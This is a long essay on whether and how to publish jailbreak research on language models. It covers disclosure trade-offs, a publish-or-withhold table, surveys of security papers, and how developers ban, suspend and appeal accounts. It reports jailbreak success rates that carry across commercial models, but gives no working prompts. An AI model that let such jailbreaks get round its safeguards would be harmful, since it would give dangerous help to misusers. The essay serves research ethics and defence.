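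Readers of papers that report only aggregate results have to trust the grading. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models and found that known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. It also found that AI graders tended to label safe answers as unsafe, an error that readers could not have noticed from the two percentages alone. Researchers can make aggregate results more convincing, without giving attackers much help, by publishing their grading rules, the number of trials, the model versions, and how often human graders agreed with the automatic ones.

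Even a general description of a jailbreak can reveal more than its author intends. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned published jailbreak papers into working programs to compare the attacks under the same conditions, and acknowledged that this might also make misuse easier. If others can build a program from a paper, a detailed methods section reveals nearly as much as the code. A researcher who wants to withhold the method should therefore describe the weakness and its consequences, but not the steps for exploiting it.

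Redaction works only if it removes the dangerous part. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) limited the length of potentially malicious answers in its dataset. Readers can see that the model complied, but they don't get the full instructions. However, if the full prompt is published and still works, a reader can use it to get the rest of the answer from the model. Replacing the harmful request with a placeholder may protect even less, because the reusable part of a jailbreak is often the text around the request.

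Maple and colleagues withheld their exact prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, but kept the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to review under controlled conditions. Withholding these details also keeps developers from training models to pass the benchmark. A doctoral student may be unable to check applicants and answer requests for years, as a consortium can, so she should ask her university or another institution to keep the material and decide who gets it.

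Maple and colleagues also consulted industry partners and others before deciding what to publish. This is a sensible way to find out whether a detail is more dangerous than it looks. But companies may have a commercial interest in keeping a result quiet, so researchers should ask for their advice without giving them a veto.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) takes an open approach, providing a database of prompt templates and attack features so that others can reproduce the work. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about the weaknesses on January 21, 2026, but the disclosure process was still going on when they submitted the paper. Reporting a flaw to developers first does little to protect the public if researchers publish the templates before the developers fix it.

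### The case for openness

Replication is the main scientific reason to publish prompts and code. A reported success rate may depend on a lenient grader, a few lucky trials or an unusual setting, and other researchers can best check this by rerunning the tests. Publishing this material helps most with open-weight models, because anyone can download the version used in the study. The developer of a hosted model may have changed a filter since then, so a failed replication wouldn't show that the original result was wrong.

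Publication also puts pressure on companies. The security firm modzero says in its *Disclosure Policy* that it let vendors decide when to publish ordinary software flaws for over a decade and found the results unimpressive. Vendors responded better once they faced a deadline. This is one firm's account, and it concerns flaws that a vendor can patch, but AI developers probably also respond to the prospect of bad publicity.

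Researchers can pressure a company without helping its users break the rules. They can publish a confirmed success rate and a clear account of the danger but leave out the working prompt. Moonshot contacted Mindgard after the BBC asked about Mindgard's jailbreaks, even though Mindgard had left out key details of its method.

Defenders also need information about jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and calls training on jailbreak prompts a promising way to make models more robust. The researchers shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing. Those companies could have used the prompts without a public release, so the stronger case for publication is that it helps everyone else, such as a small business that runs an open-weight model and is unlikely to be warned privately.

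*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should share code where appropriate because defenders are busy and often move more slowly than attackers. It cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited widely, so it doesn't show how often disclosure leads to attacks. The figure also supports restraint at least as well as openness, because if attackers can act within a day and a jailbreak has no fix, publishing it gives them a tool that most defenders can do little about in time.

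### The case for restraint

The simplest argument for restraint is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak prompt and use it before the developer fixes the weakness. Even if the developer quickly blocks the exact wording, readers can change it.

A jailbreak written for one model can also be dangerous on others. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful answers from one of OpenAI's open-weight models, unchanged, on five commercial models. An automatic grader judged the answers nearly or fully complete for 90% of the attacks on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had picked the 40 for their success on the first model, so a typical attack would probably do worse.

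Attacks on open-weight models may also work on commercial services, which is a problem for researchers who use the type of model to decide what to release. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), the researchers planned to publish their code, released full transcripts only for open-weight models, and withheld the text that had worked against commercial services. That protects the services from the exact attacks used on them in the study, but the open-weight transcripts might contain other attacks that would work. Before releasing prompts from an open-weight model, a researcher should ask the major developers to try them, or test them herself if she has permission.

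Dangerous answers need to be treated separately from the jailbreak that produced them. A developer can stop its model from giving instructions for a chemical weapon, but that doesn't remove a copy of those instructions from a paper's appendix. Publishing the full text also adds little to the science, because most readers can't judge whether the chemistry is right, and an expert could review the answer privately and publish a grade.

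A researcher who isn't sure how dangerous her material is has good reason to publish less at first, because releasing more later is easier than taking something back. She can start with aggregate results and add examples once the vulnerability is fixed. If she starts with the full prompts and later regrets it, she can delete her own copy but not everyone else's.

But withholding is not enough by itself. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a subject related to jailbreaking but distinct from it. Half the papers released source code or prompts and half withheld them. Withholding was the only concrete protective measure the study found in the second group, and those papers were also less likely to offer defenders even generic advice. A researcher who keeps her prompts secret without telling the developer leaves the weakness in place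 for someone else to discover.

### Known, fixed and unfixed methods

How much to publish depends largely on whether the method is already public and whether developers have fixed the weakness. The table below gives a starting point for jailbreaks that could cause serious harm. Researchers can be more open about a jailbreak that only makes a model insult a fictional character. They should never publish the dangerous answers that a jailbreak produces.

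| Level | Known method | New method with a fix | New method without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Publish | Publish | Publish after the agreed delay |
| General description | Publish and cite the original | Publish | Describe only the kind of weakness |
| Redacted examples | Publish | Publish after checking other models | Withhold |
| Artifacts on request | Offer to checked researchers | Offer to checked researchers | Give to affected developers and a trusted reviewer |
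| Full prompts and code | Publish only if they add little to what is already public | Publish only if they also fail on other models | Withhold |

The case for withholding a known method is weak because anyone who would misuse it can already read about it. Secrecy would mostly hinder replication. But researchers should be careful about what they call known. A particular prompt may be new and work much better, even if the general approach has been in the literature for years. A finding that an old method still works on a new model is also new information, as it was with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the researcher should notify the developer even if she doesn't need to hide the method.

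After a developer blocks a new jailbreak, the strongest remaining reason to withhold it is that it may work on other models. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in one company's chat model, and the company blocks it and confirms the fix with enough trials. If the prompts also fail on the other leading models, publishing them could help defenders with little risk. If they work on three of those models, she should warn the other developers and wait. Older open-weight models may never get a fix, so she also has to consider how much harm someone could do with a jailbroken one. If such a model is weak and gives only vague answers, its vulnerability is a poor reason to keep the method secret forever.

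The hardest case is a new jailbreak method with no fix, because the reasons to publish and to withhold are both strongest then. The developer may need pressure, and customers may want to know that the safeguards are unreliable, but a working prompt would be most useful to a misuser before a fix exists. The best compromise is usually to publish the success rate, the affected models and the kind of harm, and to share the prompts only with people who can fix or confirm the problem. If the developer keeps ignoring the report, the researcher can say so publicly without releasing the prompts.

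Sometimes nobody is left to produce a fix. Lent and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients may have a right to know about the flaw, but the news could cause distress without making them safer. An open-weight model that its developer has abandoned raises a similar question, but companies that still run the model can replace it or add their own filter, so telling them does some good. A researcher could warn them through a computer emergency response team or another trusted group, and give the public only a general warning.

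### What 1,154 security papers show

Published papers are of limited help with these decisions. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 papers from the 2024 proceedings of ACM CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, NDSS and USENIX Security. They recorded whether each paper left out ethics, discussed it in the main text or had a separate section on it, and whether it mentioned responsible disclosure or vulnerability disclosure. They also looked for considerations that matched the Menlo principles, such as informed consent.

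Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together. Two of them then worked through batches of 30, and all three met after each batch to settle doubtful cases. After 460 papers, one person coded each remaining paper, with meetings twice a week about unclear ones. The lead author also checked a random 10% of the full set. This was a careful process for so many papers, but most had only one coder, who could have missed a discussion that used unfamiliar terms.

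Of the papers reviewed, 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others had no vulnerability to disclose, so this figure isn't a compliance rate. A mention also doesn't show whether the researchers contacted the right company or gave it enough time. Fewer papers, 159, discussed balancing or reducing risks, which is closer to the reasoning a researcher needs when deciding what to publish.

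Sri Ramulu and colleagues could rarely work out the deeper reasoning behind researchers' decisions from their papers. Some researchers wrote only that they had followed ethical guidelines, without naming them. In interviews, researchers often described relying on instinct and experience, or settling questions in conversations with colleagues that may never make it into a paper. Several had also dropped ideas on ethical grounds, so some of the clearest examples of restraint are missing from the published record.

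The team published its codebook and overall figures but withheld some of its data on individual papers, because it didn't want anyone to use the data to shame researchers. This seems reasonable, although it means outsiders can't fully check the coding.

The study covers computer security research in general, so its figures don't show how jailbreak researchers behave. There appears to be no published count limited to jailbreak papers. The closest is probably a survey by Lent and colleagues of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. They recorded whether each paper mentioned coordinated disclosure and whether its code was public, and concluded that responsible disclosure was not widely adopted. But they searched for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" rather than "jailbreak", and they excluded preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears.

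### Three preprints from 2026

Three recent preprints show how differently researchers can handle disclosure. They are not a representative sample.

- Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, withheld the attack prompts and told no developer, on the grounds that the weakness was already known.
- Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, gave developers no advance notice, but released their code and offered details of the successful attacks to any affected developer that asked.
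- Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues released their code but reserved the full set of successful templates for the affected developers.

Owiredu-Ashley had a good reason not to wait for a fix, since the general approach was already in the literature. That was a weaker reason not to tell the developers at all, because a company may know about a type of attack without knowing that it works on the current model, and a short report would have taken little effort.

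Alotaibi and Ahmed's offer has a similar weakness, because a developer has to find the preprint before asking for the details. They said they notified no one because their test requests came from public benchmarks, their strategies came from published work, and they were not releasing the full set of attacks. In future, they intend to notify developers before submission if they find previously unreported kinds of attack. That is a better default, though developers would benefit from hearing about known kinds too.

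Sharing successful templates only with developers gets the evidence to the people who can use it, but releasing the code can undo much of the protection this provides. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people can use their released code to generate their own attacks. A misuser without the finished prompts then needs some time and computing power, but isn't stopped. If a program can reliably produce dangerous jailbreaks, the researcher should treat it as carefully as the prompts.

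Disclosure statements would be more useful if they were more specific. For example, Rivasseau wrote that he was "not releasing our findings for now" in a paper that anyone can now read. A clear statement would list what the researcher has released and withheld, when she notified each developer, who can request the withheld material, and what would lead her to release more.

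## What happens when rules are broken, and how widely they are adopted

The most likely penalty for a researcher who breaks a developer's rules is losing her account. A bounty platform can also ban her, and a court can order her to pay damages. Of these penalties, losing an account usually requires the least proof and comes with the least explanation, which is a problem for researchers wrongly flagged by an automated filter.

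### Suspensions, platform penalties and lawsuits

A developer can suspend an account as soon as its monitoring flags something. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, trying to get past a model's safeguards can put a user's account at risk on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI can also disable an account because people shared it improperly, evaded access limits or didn't complete an identity check. Testers who share a login could therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to their prompts. Google can restrict Gemini after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the user's whole Google account, so a researcher who tests Gemini from the account she uses for email is putting her email at risk too.

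All three companies let users appeal. OpenAI's users can follow the link in the notice or fill in an online form, and Google's should follow the instructions they receive. Claude users have to log in with the blocked account to reach the form, if the system lets them. The companies have not published a uniform deadline for deciding appeals, so a researcher can't know whether she will get her account back before a paper is due. Kiến Thức advises users to explain their purpose briefly, to export data regularly while the account still works, and not to open a new account after a block, because doing so could count against them.

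Bounty platforms mostly punish bad reporting. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated security-testing tool, describes penalties that HackerOne introduced in May 2026 for misusing AI. The first offence brings a final warning, the second a 12-month suspension, and the third a permanent ban. Misuse includes describing parts of a system that don't exist, leaving out proof that the flaw works, inventing patches, submitting many poor reports to claim priority, submitting out-of-scope reports, and generating excessive traffic.

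A jailbreak researcher could break these rules by letting a chatbot write her report and not checking it. She could also break them in good faith if her jailbreak works only some of the time and nobody else can reproduce it, which is another reason to report the success rate.

A developer that wants damages has to go to court or arbitration and usually prove a loss. If a researcher paid for a few hundred prompts and reported what she found, a loss would be hard to prove. A court hears both sides and gives reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. But the researcher may have to pay a lawyer long before the case is decided, so even a weak claim can frighten her into dropping a study.

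Longpre and colleagues did not report any lawsuit by a developer against a jailbreak researcher in their 2024 paper. The reprisals they described against people testing generative AI were account suspensions, while their examples of lawsuits against researchers came from conventional computer security. The closest AI example they gave was the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI. OpenAI tried to have it dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an academic, because OpenAI was the defendant and the newspaper was gathering evidence for its own claim. But it does show that a developer may be willing to call prompting "hacking" in court. The paper is more than two years old, so it can't rule out a later lawsuit.

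| Who acts | Possible triggers | Explanation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT account | Policy violations, improper sharing, evaded limits, incomplete identity checks | A category of violation, in one reported case | Link in the notice, or online form |
| Google, Gemini account | Repeated violations | Some justification, as of March 2024 | Instructions in the notice |
| Anthropic, Claude account | Repeated violations, breach of terms, account created in an unsupported region | No justification found in March 2024 | Form, after logging in with the blocked account |
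| HackerOne | False, unproven, mass-produced or out-of-scope reports | None reported | None reported |
| Court | A claim by the developer | Written claim and reasoned decision | Usually to a higher court |

### The artist who tested Midjourney

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They understandably withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check whether those researchers had also broken rules that a safe harbor would leave in place.

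In 2024, Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, justification or a refund, and such suspensions can soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts harder to open. If he is the Midjourney user in the US Copyright Office's example, he still finished his project from two more accounts, so the suspensions made the study more expensive and legally riskier but did not stop it.

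Southen co-wrote the safe harbor paper, so its account is well informed but gives only his side. He was also testing whether the model copied copyrighted images, not whether its safeguards could keep it from giving dangerous help. Still, a developer that suspends people for embarrassing findings about copyright could also suspend them for findings about jailbreaks.

Midjourney also threatened legal action in its terms, warning users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues interpret this as a deterrent to research on copyright. The clause is aimed at infringers, but a researcher who prompts for a famous film character to see whether the model copies it might reasonably worry that Midjourney would accuse her of infringement.

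### OpenAI's error in its cyber access program

In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, a tier of its Trusted Access for Cyber program. People in this tier get fewer refusals when they use certain models for security work. OpenAI explained that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process, and wrote, "This was our error." It did not say how many people were affected.

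The explanation could mean that OpenAI removed people who qualified, or that it had mistakenly approved people without checking them properly and removed them when it noticed. If they had qualified all along, OpenAI should have restored their access without asking them to verify again. Otherwise, asking was reasonable, although they had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI told the people affected to reapply under its current requirements and did not guarantee that they would regain access. As of August 20, its verification process allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff could not override or explain a result. Someone who finished the process and still had no access could reply to OpenAI's email with details, but OpenAI did not promise a new decision in response.

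In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that he lost his approved access after more than a month. He said that he verified again as instructed, that the system marked him ineligible, and that support staff told him they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one. Nobody has confirmed his claims, and he may have failed a requirement that OpenAI had good reason to apply, but he had no way to find out which one.

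By late November, OpenAI had relaxed the rule against retries. Applicants could try again if the verification system offered another attempt, but support staff still couldn't override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Members could lose access without being suspected of misuse, for example by turning off a required security setting. To regain access, they had to verify their identity again, and OpenAI could still refuse them.

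The people who lost access had permission to use OpenAI's models for security work, not to jailbreak them, but researchers who rely on vetted access for a jailbreak study could lose it through the same kind of mistake. Suppose a team is comparing a public model with a less restricted version to measure what a jailbreak adds. If it loses the less restricted version halfway through, its results from the public model may be of little use. It would be sensible to run a small set of trials on both versions first, so that the team has some results to compare even if it loses access.

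### A ban for "Cyber Abuse"

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's email gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse" without identifying any particular activity, and included an appeal button. About two days earlier, log4j had posted a series about gaining full control of a Samsung television at home to find out what data it collected.

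The researcher denied using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and blamed the ban on reverse engineering (taking compiled software apart to learn how it works). The ban reportedly cost log4j about $500. Some of this may be right, but almost all the evidence comes from the person OpenAI banned. The post announcing the ban didn't mention the television, so the timing is only weak evidence that the ban and the television were connected. According to Kiến Thức, OpenAI had not confirmed the reason for the ban as of October 28.

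IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, later responded to the wider complaints by saying people should not be banned simply for reverse engineering devices. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. His comments make log4j's explanation more plausible, but they don't establish what happened to that account.

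It is difficult to appeal when the only explanation given is "Cyber Abuse", because an innocent user has to guess which of several months of conversations caused the trouble. If OpenAI had named a date or a type of request, log4j could have explained the purpose of the work and shown who owned the television. Developers have a good reason to be vague, since a precise explanation could help an attacker avoid the filter. But a company could give the date and general subject of the flagged conversation without revealing how it detected the problem.

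Other users' reports suggest appeals can be unpredictable. CafeF describes one person who said OpenAI rejected an appeal with a form letter in less than an hour, and another who said it restored an account about 20 minutes after several appeals. Neither story is verified, and OpenAI has published no figures on similar bans. If both are accurate, appealing repeatedly may affect the outcome more than it should.

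After the ban, log4j bought three more computers to run models at home, but thought the expense made sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, told IBTimes UK that the restrictions were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. Developers can't monitor what people do with models on their own computers, so overly strict enforcement may reduce what developers know about misuse. Buying hardware also doesn't help a jailbreak researcher who needs to test a hosted service.

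### Why developers act before they know someone's intent

Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 whose work looked close to research on biological weapons, but it could not establish whether they meant harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, describes one researcher who reached Claude from an unsupported region with an automatically generated account, using computers in the United States to hide their location. Anthropic also found requests through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties.

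In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads and how it evades immunity. Such a study can be legitimate. Anthropic acted because the researchers both worked on sensitive biology and had tried to hide what they were doing. That decision is hard to fault, because an honest scientist who loses access to Claude can still write a grant proposal, while helping someone build a more dangerous virus could lead to many deaths.

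A developer that acts on suspicion will block some honest people, even with a very accurate filter. Suppose it monitors a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. A filter that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest will also flag about 1,000 innocent users. More than 90% of the flagged accounts would then be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because serious attackers are rare. This is a strong reason to have a person review flagged accounts quickly and to try milder measures before a ban. OpenAI already blocks or slows some cyber requests, or redirects them to another model, without closing the account.

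To find out whether a model notices a dangerous purpose, a jailbreak researcher may have to hide that purpose from the model, but she doesn't have to hide it from the developer. If she registers the test's account, dates and subject in advance, the developer can distinguish her from the people Anthropic blocked. If she instead disguises her location and opens accounts under invented names, she is behaving much as they did and should not expect a safe harbor to protect her.

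### When a developer breaks its own rules

A legal safe harbor is most useful as a defence. If a developer promises not to sue over certain research and then sues anyway, the researcher can cite the promise in court to argue that the developer authorized her work. She needs a dated copy of the promise and records showing that she met its conditions. Even a strong defence doesn't guarantee that she will recover her legal costs, because each side in a United States lawsuit normally pays its own.

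Researchers would find it much harder to use a safe harbor to get an account back. Even under the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, a developer could argue that it made the "reasonable efforts" it had promised and still got one case wrong. Terms of service also often require arbitration and cap the company's liability, so a researcher who loses a year's work might recover only a month's subscription fee.

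Regulators can sometimes help. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, which might include publicly promising to protect researchers and then routinely banning them. But it chooses its cases and would be unlikely to pursue one over a single account. In the EU, a banned researcher can ask the company for the personal data it holds about her. If software alone made the decision to ban her, she may also have a right to human review, but she would have to argue that losing a research account affected her significantly enough to qualify.

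Evaluators covered by the EU Code of Practice depend on the Commission to act for them. A researcher in a dispute with a company on HackerOne can complain to the platform, which probably has more influence over its customer than she does.

If a developer doesn't answer a report, the researcher usually has no legal way to force a reply and can only turn to CERT/CC or go public. Enforcement is uneven because the developer can close the researcher's account within minutes for breaking its rules, but may take months to follow its own.

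Developers could reduce this imbalance and still act quickly. They could suspend an account first, then tell the researcher which conversation was flagged, have someone who wasn't involved review the decision, and answer within a fixed time. The deadline matters because a fair answer does the researcher little good if it arrives after the study has ended.

### Measuring adoption

A company can endorse a framework, write its protections into binding terms, or act on them when a real case arises. These stages are easy to confuse. Anthropic, for example, has endorsed the EU Code of Practice, but the published terms of its jailbreak bounty don't include the Code's time limit on secrecy. OpenAI changed its written rules in response to the 2024 safe harbor proposal, but outsiders can't tell whether it acts on the change without seeing what happened to researchers who relied on it.

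The best available count of written safe harbors covers conventional security. pwnkit examined the 590 HackerOne programs visible to one logged-in researcher on May 6, 2026, and found that 171 (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. It didn't measure adoption of the AI safe harbor, which was probably lower because that safe harbor was only four months old and customers have to opt in. The most informative figure would be the AI safe harbor's adoption rate among programs with an AI system in scope, since it isn't relevant to the others.

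The count has other weaknesses. pwnkit sells to people who run automated tests, and it hasn't published its raw data. Its page is dated May 6 but describes a change HackerOne made on May 11, so either the date is wrong or someone edited the page later. pwnkit also calls the safe harbor the best predictor that a program is ready for AI tools, since 20 of the 21 highest-scoring programs had it. That result is partly circular, because having the safe harbor was one of the six things that raised a program's score.

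pwnkit's other figures help to show how far a written promise is from a usable one. Of the 590 programs, 135 had paused submissions, so a researcher could not report anything to them at the time. Another 23 advertised payments but listed no usable targets in the part of HackerOne's system that software can read. A researcher would have to search such a program's written policy to find out what its safe harbor protects.

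Many programs also restrict the scripts that a jailbreak study needs to run hundreds of trials. pwnkit found that 131 programs banned automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 didn't mention it, and only two explicitly allowed it. It sorted the policies by searching for keywords, so it probably misclassified some. A researcher should get permission for her script as well as for the jailbreaks, because breaking a program's ban on automation violates HackerOne's code of conduct even if the finding is good.

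Among the leading developers, endorsement is more common than binding protection for jailbreak research. The last column below is based on individual cases, so it shows what a company has done at least once rather than how it usually behaves.

| Developer | Endorsed the EU Code | Written terms on jailbreak research | Action in a reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Safe harbor for "model issues research", but a ban on unsolicited safety testing | Useful replies to Rivasseau within days |
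| Anthropic | Yes | Permission for accepted bounty participants; a cyber reporting channel open to anyone | New classifier after Amazon's report; no meaningful feedback to Rivasseau at first |
| Google | Yes | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure program | No reply to Rivasseau |
| Meta | No | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure program | None reported |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety and Security chapter only | Jailbreaks excluded from whatever disclosure program it has | Automated reply to Barton-Cooper |

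Only developers hold the figures needed to measure the last stage properly, such as how many researchers they suspended, how many appealed, how long they took to answer appeals and how many accounts they restored. Longpre and colleagues cited a 2023 audit in which companies met, on average, only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation, but that audit is too old to describe current practice. Developers could publish the appeal figures without naming anyone or revealing any jailbreaks, and researchers could then see whether a promise of protection had made any difference to the people who relied on it.
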